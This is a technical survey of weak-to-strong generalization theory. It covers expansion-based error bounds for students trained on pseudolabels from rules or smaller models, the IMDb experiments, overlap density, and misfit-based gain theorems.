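The simplest bound on the student's error is *d* + *a*, because whenever the student is wrong, either it disagrees with the pseudolabel or the pseudolabel is also wrong. Expansion reduces the contribution of *a*, and the middle term becomes negative when *c* exceeds 2/3. The last term accounts for examples on which the student is inconsistent, and it rises steeply as *a* approaches one half. For a perfectly robust student, the theorem guarantees correction whenever *d* is below 1.5 × *c* × *a*.

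Two conditions apply. First, the correctly labeled examples must expand to the mislabeled ones, with *q* below ¾(1 − 2*a*). Second, the share of examples on which the student disagrees with the pseudolabel or is not robust must be at most (1 − *a* + 3*ca*)/4. In the example with 1,000 reviews, that limit is 0.32, and the student's 0.192 satisfies it. The second condition ensures that the student has learned enough from the correct labels for its correct predictions to extend to the mislabeled examples. A perfectly robust student must be right on at least three quarters of the correctly labeled examples, which is where the 3 in the formula comes from.

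The bound is loose because it uses only those three quarters, even if the student does better. Here it gives 0.192 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = 15.2%, well above 8.8%. In fact, it can never guarantee that a perfectly robust student more than halves the rule's error rate. An appendix contains a tighter version:

*e* ≤ (*d* − *a*(2*c′* − 1) + 2*c′ar*) / (1 − 2*c′a*), where *c′* = *c*/(1 − *a* + *ca*).

For the same 1,000 reviews, *c′* is 0.833 and the bound is exactly 8.8%.

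The tighter version includes an older result as a special case. Suppose the rule uses only a review's title, the student uses only its body, and title and body are statistically independent within each class. Let reviews with the same body be neighbors. The student gives neighbors the same label, so it is robust everywhere and *c* = 1. The bound becomes (*d* − *a*)/(1 − 2*a*), which Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proved in 1998 for co-training, a method in which two models learn from separate views of the same data. If the rule is wrong 20% of the time, the student must disagree with it at least 20% of the time, and if it disagrees exactly 20% of the time, it makes no errors.

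A smaller *d* gives a better guarantee, even though a student can improve on its supervisor only by disagreeing with it. Another line of theory treats disagreement as the measure of success. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) characterizes the student's gain over its supervisor by how much the two disagree. The example shows how both views can be right. The student's 192 disagreements consist of 152 corrections and 40 new mistakes, for a net gain of 112. If it made no new mistakes, its gain would equal its disagreement. Lang and colleagues have to allow for new mistakes, so in their bound any disagreement beyond what expansion requires weakens the guarantee.

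### Examples without a label

Uncovered examples have no pseudolabel for the student to correct or copy. The coverage theorem bounds the student's error on these examples using what its answers on them imply for their covered neighbors.

Suppose the student is wrong on a share *t* of the uncovered positive reviews. If it is robust, it is also wrong on their correctly labeled neighbors, so it disagrees with the pseudolabels there. It is right on the remaining 1 − *t*, and therefore on their mislabeled neighbors, where it also disagrees with the pseudolabels. With the numbers above, the mistakes lead to at least 0.8 × *t* × 800 disagreements and the correct answers to at least 0.8 × (1 − *t*) × 200, for a total of at least 160 + 480*t*. The student disagrees with only 192 pseudolabels, so *t* is at most 32/480, or 6.7%.

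In general, if *s* is the share of uncovered examples on which the student is not robust,

*t* ≤ *s* × (1 + *a*/(1 − 2*a*)) + the larger of *q* and (*d* − *ca*)/(*c*(1 − 2*a*)).

The theorem assumes that the student's mistakes on uncovered examples expand to the correctly labeled set and that its correct answers expand to the mislabeled set. It also assumes that *d* + *s* < *c*(1 − *q* − *a*). This inequality includes *q* because a group of mistakes smaller than *q* might have no covered neighbors, in which case the pseudolabels cannot reveal it.

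Surprisingly, mislabeled neighbors tighten the bound. A student that is right on uncovered examples must also disagree with the weak labels on some of their mislabeled neighbors, so less of its total disagreement can come from mistakes. Lang and colleagues also prove a version of the bound without this second kind of expansion. For the same reviews, that version gives 0.192/(0.8 × 0.8) = 30% instead of 6.7%.

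In the OpenAI experiments, the supervisor labels everything, so only the correction theorem has any work to do there.

### Students that are mostly consistent

A neural network is unlikely to be perfectly robust. Almost any review probably has some strange paraphrase that would flip the student's answer, and if one such paraphrase disqualifies a review, *r* could be close to 1. Wei and colleagues' theorem has this weakness. Lang and colleagues note that models trained on pseudolabels improve on their supervisors without any special training for robustness, so a theory that depends on such training would miss most of the cases of interest.

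Their solution is to count a student as robust at an example if it gives at most a share *η* of the neighbors a different label from the example. The student then only needs to be consistent on average. Suppose the student labels the two texts differently in 1% of random pairs of a review and a paraphrase. With *η* = 0.1, at most 1%/0.1 = 10% of reviews can fail the test, since otherwise the average would be above 1%.

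In return, the data must satisfy a stricter form of expansion. A group of correctly labeled reviews may have many mislabeled neighbors, but only through a few rare paraphrases. If the student changes its answer on those paraphrases, correct answers never reach the mislabeled reviews. Robust expansion rules this out by requiring that a group's neighborhood stay large even without the connections that add most to it, up to a share *η* of the total weight. A connection's weight depends on how common its two texts are. Both theorems still hold when robust expansion replaces ordinary expansion.

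A higher *η* disqualifies fewer examples, but it requires expansion to hold even when more connections are lost.

### The test on movie reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on the IMDb reviews, with the two-word rule as supervisor and the SentenceBERT classifier as student. The dataset has 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews, half of them positive. The rule covers 6% of reviews, so about 1,500 training reviews get a pseudolabel. They trained the student five times, each time on a random 80% of the covered reviews, and used the pseudolabels of the other 20% to decide when to stop training.

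On average, the student classified 81.8% of all test reviews correctly, compared with 89.4% for the same classifier trained on true labels. The rule would score about 51.9% if it guessed at random wherever it abstains, so the PGR is (81.8 − 51.9)/(89.4 − 51.9) = 0.80. Nearly all of the student's gain over the rule is coverage expansion, since the rule leaves 94% of the reviews unlabeled.

Measuring expansion is harder than measuring accuracy. A random sample of reviews is unlikely to contain two that are paraphrases of each other, so the team had to generate neighbors. For a review like number 4, a paraphrase model would first rewrite the text without either trigger word, which gives an uncovered neighbor. GPT-4 would then paraphrase a sentence to include "incredible", which gives a correctly labeled neighbor. A classifier trained on true labels filtered out paraphrases whose sentiment seemed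 to have changed.

To estimate *c* for correction, the team took the correctly labeled reviews that a trained student got right. They divided the share of mislabeled reviews whose manufactured neighbor was in that group by the group's share of all correctly labeled reviews. They repeated this for all five students and kept the lowest value.

In the results table, the student's figures are the worst of the five runs, and all the bounds leave out the terms for examples on which the student is not robust.

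| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rule's error on covered reviews (*a*) | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Student's disagreement with the rule (*d*) | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Measured expansion (*c*) | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Bound on covered error, main text | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Bound on covered error, tighter version | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's error on covered reviews | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Bound on uncovered error | 0.37 | 0.33 |
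| Student's error on uncovered reviews | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The main-text bounds on covered error come from the correction theorem:

- Negative: 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.5 × 0.848) = 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09
- Positive: 0.29 + 0.33 × (1 − 1.5 × 0.497) = 0.29 + 0.08 = 0.37

Lang and colleagues report 0.05 for negative reviews instead of 0.09 because they used the tighter version of the bound from the appendix. In that version, *c′* is 0.862 and the bound is (0.12 − 0.11 × 0.725)/(1 − 2 × 0.862 × 0.11) = 0.040/0.810 = 0.05. For positive reviews, the two versions agree to two decimals.

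The theory distinguishes negative reviews, where the student corrected the rule, from positive reviews, where it did not. For negative reviews, both bounds are below the rule's error rate of 0.11. For positive reviews, the bound is above the rule's error rate of 0.33, and in its worst run the student was slightly less accurate than the rule.

The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because a bound above the rule's error rate means only that the theorem can't guarantee correction, not that correction will fail. Averaged over the five runs, the student correctly classified 69.1% of covered positive reviews, compared with 67.1% for the rule. The standard deviation was 4.6 points, so the runs neither establish correction on positive reviews nor rule it out.

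On uncovered reviews, the team used a version of the theorem that allows different amounts of expansion to the correctly labeled and the mislabeled sets. For negative reviews, expansion was 0.16 to the correctly labeled set and 0.98 to the mislabeled set. For positive reviews, the values were 0.75 and 0.55. The resulting error bounds of 0.37 and 0.33 are better than guessing, and the student's error was below both. Without expansion to the mislabeled set, the bounds would be 0.12/(0.16 × 0.89) = 0.84 and 0.29/(0.75 × 0.67) = 0.58, both worse than guessing.

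Even setting coverage aside, the correction theorem of Wei and colleagues would not apply to the positive reviews in the same data. The theorem requires that expansion from the student's mistakes on mislabeled examples to their correctly labeled neighbors exceed *a*/(1 − *a*). For positive reviews, the measured expansion was 0.32, below the threshold of 0.49. For negative reviews, it was 0.17, above the threshold of 0.12.

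### How far the test reaches

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are limited in scope. They used one dataset, one rule and one pretrained representation. The rule mislabels only about a hundred of the negative reviews in a set of 25,000, so the measured expansion for that class rests on few examples.

The omitted robustness terms could matter a good deal. If the student were inconsistent on more than about 7% of covered negative reviews, the main-text bound would rise above 0.11 and no longer guarantee correction. The tighter version would guarantee it up to about a quarter. The coverage theorem allows less inconsistency. For negative reviews it requires *d* + *s* to stay below 0.16 × 0.89 = 0.14, and *d* alone is 0.12, so inconsistency on just over 2% of uncovered reviews would make the theorem inapplicable. The team also measured ordinary expansion, but a student that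 is only consistent on average needs robust expansion, which can be lower.

The search for the worst-expanding set is another weak point. The theorems require a value of *c* that holds for every student the training method might produce, and the team looked at only five. A sixth might have produced a set that expands less, which would make the published bounds too optimistic. Lang and colleagues prove that a large enough sample gives a reliable estimate of *c*, but the proof assumes one can find the worst set in the sample, and they know of no efficient way to do so. In the other direction, the estimate for any given set is probably too low, because the team generated only one neighbor per review, and a review whose one neighbor falls outside a group may have other neighbors inside it.

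The most serious limit for weak-to-strong generalization is that checking expansion requires true labels, both to identify wrong pseudolabels and to filter paraphrases. For tasks that people cannot evaluate, expansion would have to remain an assumption, and it could fail badly. If people misjudge an entire type of problem and nothing they judge correctly resembles it, then *c* is zero on those problems, as with the French reviews, and the theorem gives no reason to expect correction.

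The test also relied on knowing how the supervisor works. The team could turn a mislabeled review into a correctly labeled one because they knew which word to swap. The theorems also apply when the supervisor is a small language model, but nobody has a list of the words that cause its errors. One could sample many paraphrases of a mislabeled review and check which ones the small model labels correctly, but this would take more work and might not turn up any. This experiment would provide better evidence about whether the two settings are alike than another test with rules, because it would compare *c* for two kinds of supervisor on the same data.

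The theory also does not explain how training produces a robust student. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes the training of a small nonlinear network that learns from a linear one. When data are abundant, the student corrects labels early in training, but training for too long can undo the improvement.

Lang and colleagues suggest what a training method based on expansion might look like, though they do not propose one. It would involve choosing neighborhoods and a type of student for which the data expand, then fitting the pseudolabels while keeping the student as consistent as possible across neighbors. *DC-W2S* (2026) takes a similar approach to training models that judge individual steps of biological reasoning. It includes a proof that requiring consistency across a step's neighborhood does not worsen the usual generalization bound. But that bound concerns error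 on the weak labels, so it does not replace the link to true labels that expansion provides.

### A less favorable theory

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues developed a theory at the same time as Lang and colleagues but came to a much less favorable view of training on weak labels (*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, 2025). In their theory, the strong model already contains a mixture of "concepts", or ways of responding, and the weak supervisor indicates which one people want. One of their examples is a chatbot that should talk like a pirate. The weak model has the right style but gets facts wrong, while the strong model has the factual knowledge but uses its ordinary style.

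In their model, the outputs are numbers, and finetuning pulls the student toward the weak labels while a penalty of strength *η* (unrelated to the *η* above) holds it near its starting point. If the weak labels are biased, the student's expected squared error is at least

(1/(1 + *η*))² × (weak model's squared bias) + (*η*/(1 + *η*))² × (strong model's squared bias),

plus a further term that is never negative. With *η* = 1, a quarter of each squared bias remains, however much data the student sees. Both sources are off target, and blending them does not in general hit it.

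The two theories conflict mainly because they assume different kinds of error. Lang and colleagues assume that most pseudolabels in each class are exactly right, so correct answers can spread from them. When the output is a number and the supervisor is biased, almost every label is a little wrong, so there is no correctly labeled set to start from. With two classes, the same small bias would change the label only for examples near the boundary. Labeling functions usually choose among a few classes, so Lang and colleagues' assumption fits them more naturally. The other theory may fit better for supervisors who write or grade long answers.

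Random noise is less of a problem in the transfer-learning theory, since a student can average it out. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for high-dimensional linear regression. A student can filter out much of its teacher's random variation, but what the teacher is structurally unable to represent limits how well the student can do.

Somerstep and colleagues propose refining weak labels before training on them. They prompt the strong model with several weakly labeled examples, have it answer each training question again, and finetune it on the new answers. In one case, the weak model, Falcon 7B, answered in the style of a pirate and wrongly named John Wayne as the star of *The Left Handed Gun*. The strong model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was given other pirate-style answers as examples. It kept the style but correctly named Paul Newman.

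Their experiments show the tradeoff between content and style that refinement is meant to avoid. Llama 2 7B supervised GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o graded answers to TruthfulQA questions from 1 to 10 for content and style. Refinement scored 7.33 for content and 7.99 for style. Training through an intermediate model, which OpenAI had also tried, scored 8.42 for style but only 3.79 for content. A stand-in for OpenAI's confidence loss scored 7.92 for content but only 2.38 for style.

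*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) drops some of the earlier assumptions and finds that refined labels then also leave an error that no amount of data removes. The strong model has to infer the intended concept from flawed examples, and it continues to give some weight to wrong concepts. The paper also describes an idealized procedure that would converge to the right answer, but it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

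## Easy and hard patterns in the same example

Expansion theory requires links between correctly and wrongly labeled examples, but it does not specify what kind of data has them. In December 2024, Shin and colleagues proposed that the links come from examples that contain two patterns, one that the supervisor can use and one that only the student can. The share of such examples is the overlap density, and they expect students to outperform their supervisors by more when it is higher. They tested the proposal with both rules and small language models as supervisors.

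### Which labels teach the hard pattern

For the movie rule, the easy pattern is a trigger word such as "incredible". A hard pattern might be the phrase "beautifully acted", which the rule ignores but a student reading the whole review can learn. A review can then be one of three kinds:

- Easy-only: "Incredible. Go and see it."
- Hard-only: "Warm, funny and beautifully acted."
- Overlapping: "An incredible film, beautifully acted."

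(Some reviews contain neither pattern, but Shin and colleagues leave these out for simplicity.)

Suppose a supervisor labels all 1,000 reviews in a dataset, as a small language model would. It is right 90% of the time on reviews with an easy pattern and guesses on the rest. Suppose also that hard patterns always indicate the true sentiment.

| | Reviews | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
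| Easy-only | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| Hard-only | 300 | about 150 | about 150 |
| Overlapping | 200 | 180 | 20 |

The student can't learn the hard pattern from the easy-only reviews because they don't contain it. The hard-only reviews contain it, but their 300 labels are guesses that agree with it only half the time on average, so they provide no evidence either way on average. The student therefore has to learn the hard pattern from the overlapping reviews, where the label agrees with it 180 times and disagrees 20 times. This surplus of 160 is much larger than the chance imbalance among the guessed labels, which is typically about 17.

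If the student learns to trust the hard pattern wherever it occurs, it is right on all 500 reviews that contain the pattern and on 450 of the easy-only reviews. Its accuracy is 95%, compared with the supervisor's 78%, and 150 of its 170 additional correct answers are on hard-only reviews.

With 20 overlapping reviews instead of 200, the surplus would be only 16. In about one training set in six, the guessed labels would outweigh it, and the hard pattern would seem to indicate the wrong sentiment. Adding more easy-only or hard-only reviews would not help.

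A rule that abstains would leave the hard-only reviews unlabeled instead of guessing. The student would then train with less label noise, and its success on those reviews would count as coverage expansion.

Oh and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion for the small networks they analyze. In their model, a linear supervisor is right exactly half the time on hard-only data, whatever its weights. They prove that the student can do better when examples with both patterns outnumber hard-only examples by a large constant factor. In the invented example, 200 overlapping reviews were enough to outweigh 300 hard-only ones, so the proof's condition is stricter, but it may not be necessary for success.

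### The error bound

Shin and colleagues adapt Lang and colleagues' correction theorem to the hard-only examples of one true class. On those examples, *e* is again the student's error rate, *d* is its disagreement with the pseudolabels, and *a* is the supervisor's error rate.

For the overlapping examples of the same class that have correct pseudolabels, let *u* be the share that the student gets wrong and *r* the share on which it is not robust. Finally, let *c* measure expansion from these overlapping examples to the mislabeled hard-only ones. The theorem states that

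*e* ≤ *d* + *a* − 2*ca*(1 − *u* − *r*).

The student's error is at most its disagreement with the supervisor plus the supervisor's error, minus twice the share of examples on which expansion guarantees a correction.

Corrections are multiplied by two because each one adds to *d* without being a student error and is also a supervisor error that the student doesn't repeat. The student is right and robust on at least a fraction 1 − *u* − *r* of the correctly labeled overlapping examples, so by expansion it is also right on at least a fraction *c*(1 − *u* − *r*) of the mislabeled hard-only examples.

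In the invented example, the supervisor is wrong on half of the hard-only reviews and the student is right on all of them, so *a* and *d* are both 0.5. If the student is perfectly robust and *c* is 0.8, the bound is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2. The student's true error is zero, so the bound is loose. It still guarantees that the student improves on the supervisor, but it would not if *c* were below 0.5.

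Like the original theorem, this one requires the student to agree with the supervisor and be robust on enough examples, in this case overlapping ones. This requirement rules out a student that copies the supervisor exactly.

Overlap density does not appear in the bound. Removing half of the overlapping reviews at random might leave *a* and *c* unchanged and affect the result only by raising *u*, because the hard pattern would be harder to learn. The theorem takes *u* as given. The claim that more overlap leads to better students therefore rests on the separate argument about usable labels and on experiments.

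### Finding overlap in real data

Nobody marks real examples as easy or hard, so Shin and colleagues estimate the three groups in two steps.

1. They sort the examples by the supervisor's confidence and use a change-point method, which looks for a shift in the statistics of a sequence, to choose a cutoff. Examples below the cutoff count as hard-only, since a supervisor that finds no usable pattern should be unsure.
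2. They compare each remaining example with the hard-only group and record its greatest similarity to any member. A second change point divides these scores. High scores count as overlapping, because these examples should share the hard pattern, and low scores count as easy-only.

In the experiments, similarity is the absolute cosine similarity between two examples' representations, usually taken from a network's last layer. The team chose this measure after trying several others.

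They also prove that the second step can work in an idealized case where each group follows a bell-shaped distribution. Let *m* be the squared length of the average hard pattern, *v* the variance of the noise in each feature and *n* the number of features. The probability that an easy-only example is at least as similar to a random hard-only example as an overlapping one is at most

exp(−min(3*m*² / (16*nv*² + 18*vm*), *m*/(8*v*))).

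With 40 features, *m* = 20 and *v* = 1, this is exp(−1.2), or about 0.30. Doubling the noise variance raises it to 0.69. The theorem covers the comparison of an example with a single hard-only example, but the algorithm takes the maximum over the whole group, so the theorem supports the method without guaranteeing its accuracy in practice.

### The same test with rules and language models

In the language-model experiments, Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters supervised Llama 3 with 8 billion. The student was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on Llama 3's internal representations while Llama 3 stayed fixed. In the rule experiments, a Snorkel label model supervised a four-layer neural network on nine WRENCH datasets.

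The procedure was otherwise the same. The team fitted the supervisor on half of each training set and used it to label the other half. They then estimated which of the three groups each example belonged to and built training sets of a fixed size, with the share of overlapping examples ranging from 0% to 100%. They trained a student on each set.

The student's advantage over the supervisor generally grew with the share of overlap. Shin and colleagues describe three regimes. In the low regime, the student does worse than its supervisor because there is too little overlap or the estimate is too noisy. In the medium regime, it matches the supervisor or does slightly better, and in the high regime it approaches the strong ceiling. They illustrate each regime with one dataset from each setting, marked in the table below. The percentages are shares of the pseudolabeled half, averaged over 20 runs.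 The last column gives the average size of the training sets with controlled overlap.

| Dataset | Easy-only | Hard-only | Overlapping | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small language model as supervisor** | | | | |
| Amazon Polarity (high) | 15% | 8% | 77% | 1,150 |
| CoLA | 6% | 22% | 72% | 568 |
| SST-2 | 20% | 18% | 62% | 1,876 |
| DREAM (medium) | 10% | 31% | 59% | 1,037 |
| Twitter sentiment | 18% | 26% | 57% | 2,173 |
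| BoolQ | 19% | 30% | 50% | 1,483 |
| WiC | 15% | 37% | 49% | 1,073 |
| CosmosQA | 12% | 40% | 48% | 2,376 |
| MC-TACO | 28% | 26% | 46% | 1,250 |
| SciQ | 17% | 37% | 46% | 2,240 |
| QuaRTz (low) | 36% | 22% | 42% | 347 |
| Anthropic HH | 6% | 55% | 40% | 1,976 |
| QuAIL | 19% | 43% | 37% | 1,724 |
| MultiRC | 25% | 39% | 35% | 1,763 |
| PIQA | 13% | 56% | 32% | 1,591 |
| Social IQa | 20% | 48% | 32% | 1,578 |
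| HellaSwag | 10% | 59% | 31% | 1,545 |
| ANLI-R2 | 35% | 37% | 28% | 1,404 |
| PAWS | 36% | 51% | 13% | 663 |
| **Rules as supervisor** | | | | |
| Tennis | 20% | 2% | 78% | 754 |
| Commercial (high) | 7% | 21% | 72% | 8,988 |
| Census | 6% | 27% | 68% | 1,629 |
| Spambase | 6% | 29% | 66% | 633 |
| Yelp | 8% | 32% | 60% | 5,721 |
| YouTube | 7% | 37% | 57% | 341 |
| IMDb (medium) | 6% | 49% | 45% | 2,469 |
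| SMS | 5% | 66% | 29% | 662 |
| CDR (low) | 5% | 69% | 26% | 1,108 |

The clearest failures are QuaRTz, a set of questions about qualitative relationships, and CDR, the chemical–disease task on which RoBERTa also did worse than its rules in WRENCH. On Anthropic HH, which consists of human preferences between chatbot responses, there was hardly anything to recover because all the plotted accuracies, including the ceiling, lie between 49% and 53%.

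For the six illustrated datasets, the regime matches the natural share of overlap, which is 42%, 59% and 77% from low to high with language models, and 26%, 45% and 72% with rules. But the number of training examples rises in the same order, from 347 to 1,150 with language models and from 1,108 to 8,988 with rules, so these six datasets are not enough to separate the effect of overlap from the effect of more data.

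### Where the gains fall

If the mechanism is right, the student should improve mainly on hard-only examples. Shin and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they knew which group each example belonged to. Each example had 20 easy and 20 hard features, and the supervisor and student were both logistic regressions. The supervisor's inputs had zeros in place of the hard features. They trained the student only on overlapping examples, adding five at a time.

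The student improved most over the supervisor on hard-only test examples, where the supervisor could only guess. On easy-only examples, the student started out less accurate than the supervisor and gradually approached its accuracy. On overlapping examples, the student also started out less accurate but eventually did better than the supervisor. Training on more easy-only examples did not improve accuracy on hard-only ones. Training on more hard-only examples did not help either, because their labels were too noisy.

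The team also simulated detection errors by replacing up to 30% of the overlapping training examples with others. Hard-only replacements reduced accuracy the most because their labels were random. Easy-only replacements made little difference at first, but at 30% they noticeably reduced accuracy because the student relied too much on the easy features.

These results confirm that the mechanism can work in a setting built to satisfy its assumptions. The real-data experiments vary overlap in the training set but do not report the student's accuracy separately for each group, so they don't show whether the gains also occur on hard-only examples.

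### Choosing data for overlap

If overlap is what makes weak labels useful, people with a limited budget should collect data from sources with more of it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through a Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, 2025) recommends this. Its algorithm repeatedly picks the source with the highest estimated overlap density plus an allowance for uncertainty, √(2 log *T* / *n*), where *T* is the total number of rounds and *n* is the number of times it has sampled that source. Sources with few samples get a larger allowance, so one unlucky early sample does not rule a source out.

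On artificial data with five sources, one with 80% overlap and the others with 20% or less, the algorithm chose the best source more and more often, and its students outperformed those trained on randomly chosen sources. The team split each real dataset into two sources with estimated overlap densities of 90% and 10%. Selection improved accuracy on Amazon Polarity and DREAM, but its advantage over random choice on Amazon Polarity was less than 1.5 percentage points when students trained on all selected examples. This second test is also partly circular, because the same detection method both created the two sources and told them apart. In practice, sources would rarely differ so sharply on that measure.

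### What else could produce the curves

The simplest alternative explanation is that raising the share of overlap also makes the labels more accurate. An example counts as overlapping only if the supervisor is confident about it. Overlapping examples replace examples from the rest of the data, which are mostly low-confidence in 15 of the 19 language-model datasets and 8 of the 9 rule datasets. On CDR, 94% of the non-overlapping examples are low-confidence. A student could therefore improve as overlap increases because fewer of its labels are guesses, even if it learned no hard patterns.

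This problem is probably worst for rules that often abstain. The SMS rules cover only 41% of the training messages, and the algorithm puts 66% of messages in the hard-only group, so most messages in that group probably have no votes. Swapping them for overlapping ones would mainly replace missing information with real labels.

Amazon Polarity is better evidence for the proposed mechanism because about two thirds of its non-overlapping examples are easy-only and so have confident labels. But the remaining third are low-confidence examples, and mixing them in could lower accuracy at the low-overlap end of the curve.

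Shin and colleagues repeated the rule experiments with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, and found a similar but noisier trend. They then used a neural network to detect the overlapping examples, trained XGBoost on them, and again found a similar trend. They take this as evidence that overlap is a property of the data and not of a particular model. But more accurate labels would help almost any student, whichever model selected the examples, so these two experiments do not settle the question.

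For some rule sets, the estimates vary widely between runs. On IMDb, the algorithm found 4,485 overlapping examples on average, with a standard deviation of 2,621. On Tennis, it found 680 easy-only examples, with a standard deviation of 706. With language models, the standard deviation was never above about 105. One likely reason is that a few rules can produce only a limited number of vote combinations, so the label model's confidence takes few distinct values. A slight change in the cutoff would then move many examples from one group to another.

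The design also limits how much data each student gets. Because the 0% and 100% overlap training sets must be the same size, neither can be larger than the smaller of the overlapping and non-overlapping groups. Students with controlled overlap therefore trained on 13% to 49% of the available pseudolabeled examples (663 of 5,000 on PAWS). A poor result at 100% overlap may reflect the small training set rather than a failure of the mechanism, and training on only the overlapping examples may be worse than training on all the pseudolabeled examples.

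Similar curves in the two settings are thus weaker evidence of a common cause than they appear. Both sets of students might learn hard patterns from overlapping examples, both might benefit from cleaner labels, or the cause might differ between settings. A student can also improve without any overlap between easy and hard patterns. *Discrepancies Are Virtue* (Dong, 2025) attributes gains to differences between the features that the supervisor and student use. In that theory, as pseudolabels accumulate, the random part of the supervisor's error shrinks along directions that the supervisor uses and the student does not. The student therefore improves by filtering out noise, without learning a hard pattern.

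### Later work on overlap

Since 2024, researchers have extended and commented on the idea more than they have directly retested it. *The Overlap Paradigm*, a review on the forum LessWrong with an accompanying code toolkit, raises the concern that too much overlap could pass on the supervisor's biases. If a hard pattern only appears next to an easy one, the student has little opportunity to learn that the two can occur separately. The concern is plausible and resembles what happened in the artificial data when too many easy-only examples got into the training set, but the review adds no experiments. One of the methods in the 2026 study by Wen and colleagues is also called "Overlap Density", but it scores examples differently, so it does not replicate the earlier result.

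Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is probably more complicated than the version they studied, which has two levels of difficulty where real data may have many. All 28 of their datasets are classification tasks, and they list generative tasks, such as reasoning, as future work. It is less clear how to divide a long answer into easy and hard patterns, since one part may be easy to check and another impossible.

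A better-controlled experiment could separate overlap from label accuracy on the existing datasets. One student would train on easy-only examples and another on the same number of overlapping examples, with the same share of wrong labels in each set. If overlap itself matters, the second student should do better on hard-only test examples. If label accuracy explains the curves, the two students should do about equally well. Rules are convenient for this test because they specify the easy pattern, so a researcher can find the hard-only reviews by searching for those without a trigger word. The researcher would still need to identify which of the other reviews contain a hard pattern, but would no longer have to infer the easy pattern from the supervisor's confidence.

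## What makes the student strong, and when it copies its supervisor

A student can learn a hard pattern only if it can detect it. An end model in programmatic weak supervision may be able to do so because it receives more information than the rules use, even if it knows nothing about the task when training starts. A large language model receives no more information than a small one, but it is stronger because pretraining has already taught it most of what the task requires. When Burns and colleagues gave their largest models a prompt with five correctly labeled examples, the models did about as well on many tasks as they did after finetuning. Weak labels therefore only have to indicate which task people want such a student to do.

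Either kind of student can also learn from the labels how the supervisor produces them. Whether the student outperforms the supervisor depends largely on how hard this is to learn.

### Fitting the labels perfectly

A student that takes in more of a review than the rules do can still end up only copying them. The word-counting student that Lang and colleagues describe is a bag-of-words classifier, which scores a review by adding up a weight for each word. It could use words like "lovely" or "beautifully", but once it has copied the movie rule's two words, it fits the labels perfectly, and the training loss does not require it to use any others.

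A different training procedure can lead the same classifier to a better solution. Lang and colleagues mention L2 regularization, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. If every review the rule labels positive contains both "incredible" and "beautifully", and the student needs a total score of 1 to fit the label, putting all the weight on "incredible" gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while splitting it equally gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The regularized student therefore uses both words, and it will classify a review as positive when the review contains "beautifully" but no trigger word. In real reviews the two words wouldn't always appear together, so "beautifully" would get less weight than "incredible".

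Lang and colleagues used a linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings, which has a few hundred inputs instead of one for every word. No single input records whether "incredible" occurs. Reviews with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so this student can hardly classify a review containing a sarcastic "incredible" as positive without also raising its score for other complaints about the film. It corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews, which makes it the stronger student here despite having fewer inputs. Pretraining gave it more useful inputs and also removed the simplest way to copy the rule.

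### The gain from what a student cannot fit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem for tasks where the output is a number. Their student has a fixed representation of the input and trains only a final layer on top of it, using the supervisor's predictions as labels. The misfit is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions after training. The theorem states that

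student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where each error is the average squared distance from the true values. The student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount it fails to fit.

An example with two reviews shows why. Suppose the models rate reviews from 0 to 10, and the second review is a paraphrase of the first. The student represents both the same way, so it has to give them the same rating. If we plot the first rating against the second, every possible student lies on the diagonal. The true ratings, (7, 7), also lie on it, but the supervisor's ratings, (9, 3), do not. Training moves the student to the point on the diagonal closest to the supervisor's ratings, which is (6, 6). The lines from that point to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the supervisor's squared error therefore equals the student's squared error plus the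 squared distance between the student and the supervisor. Averaged over the two reviews, this gives 10 = 1 + 9.

| | True ratings | Supervisor | Student | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor is inconsistent | 7, 7 | 9, 3 | 6, 6 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Supervisor is consistently too low | 7, 7 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The reviews deserve different ratings | 9, 3 | 9, 3 | 6, 6 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

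In the second row, the student can represent the supervisor's mistake exactly, so the student copies it. The bag-of-words student likewise can represent the movie rule's mistake and copies it. In the third row, the supervisor is right but the student's representation leaves out a real difference, so the whole misfit is a loss.

The theorem excludes the third case by assuming that some possible student matches the truth exactly. It also assumes that the possible students form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also a possible student. This holds for a linear final layer on a frozen representation, but generally not when finetuning changes the whole network. Finally, it assumes that training finds the best fit over the entire data distribution. A second theorem drops the first and last assumptions but adds error terms. One grows with the square root of the best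 possible student's error. Another shrinks with the fourth root of the number of pseudolabels, so halving it takes 16 times as many pseudolabels.

Charikar and colleagues tested the result on three datasets of molecular properties. The student used a 12-layer pretrained transformer, and the supervisors used two-layer ones with much less pretraining. The gain was close to the misfit. The theorem also suggests a way to choose among students of different supervisors, which is to take the one with the lowest supervisor's error minus misfit. On one dataset, the student with the lowest value (0.897) also had the lowest true error (1.071) of the eight students. All eight true errors exceeded the criterion, by 0.04 to 0.17, so the gains were somewhat smaller than the misfit.

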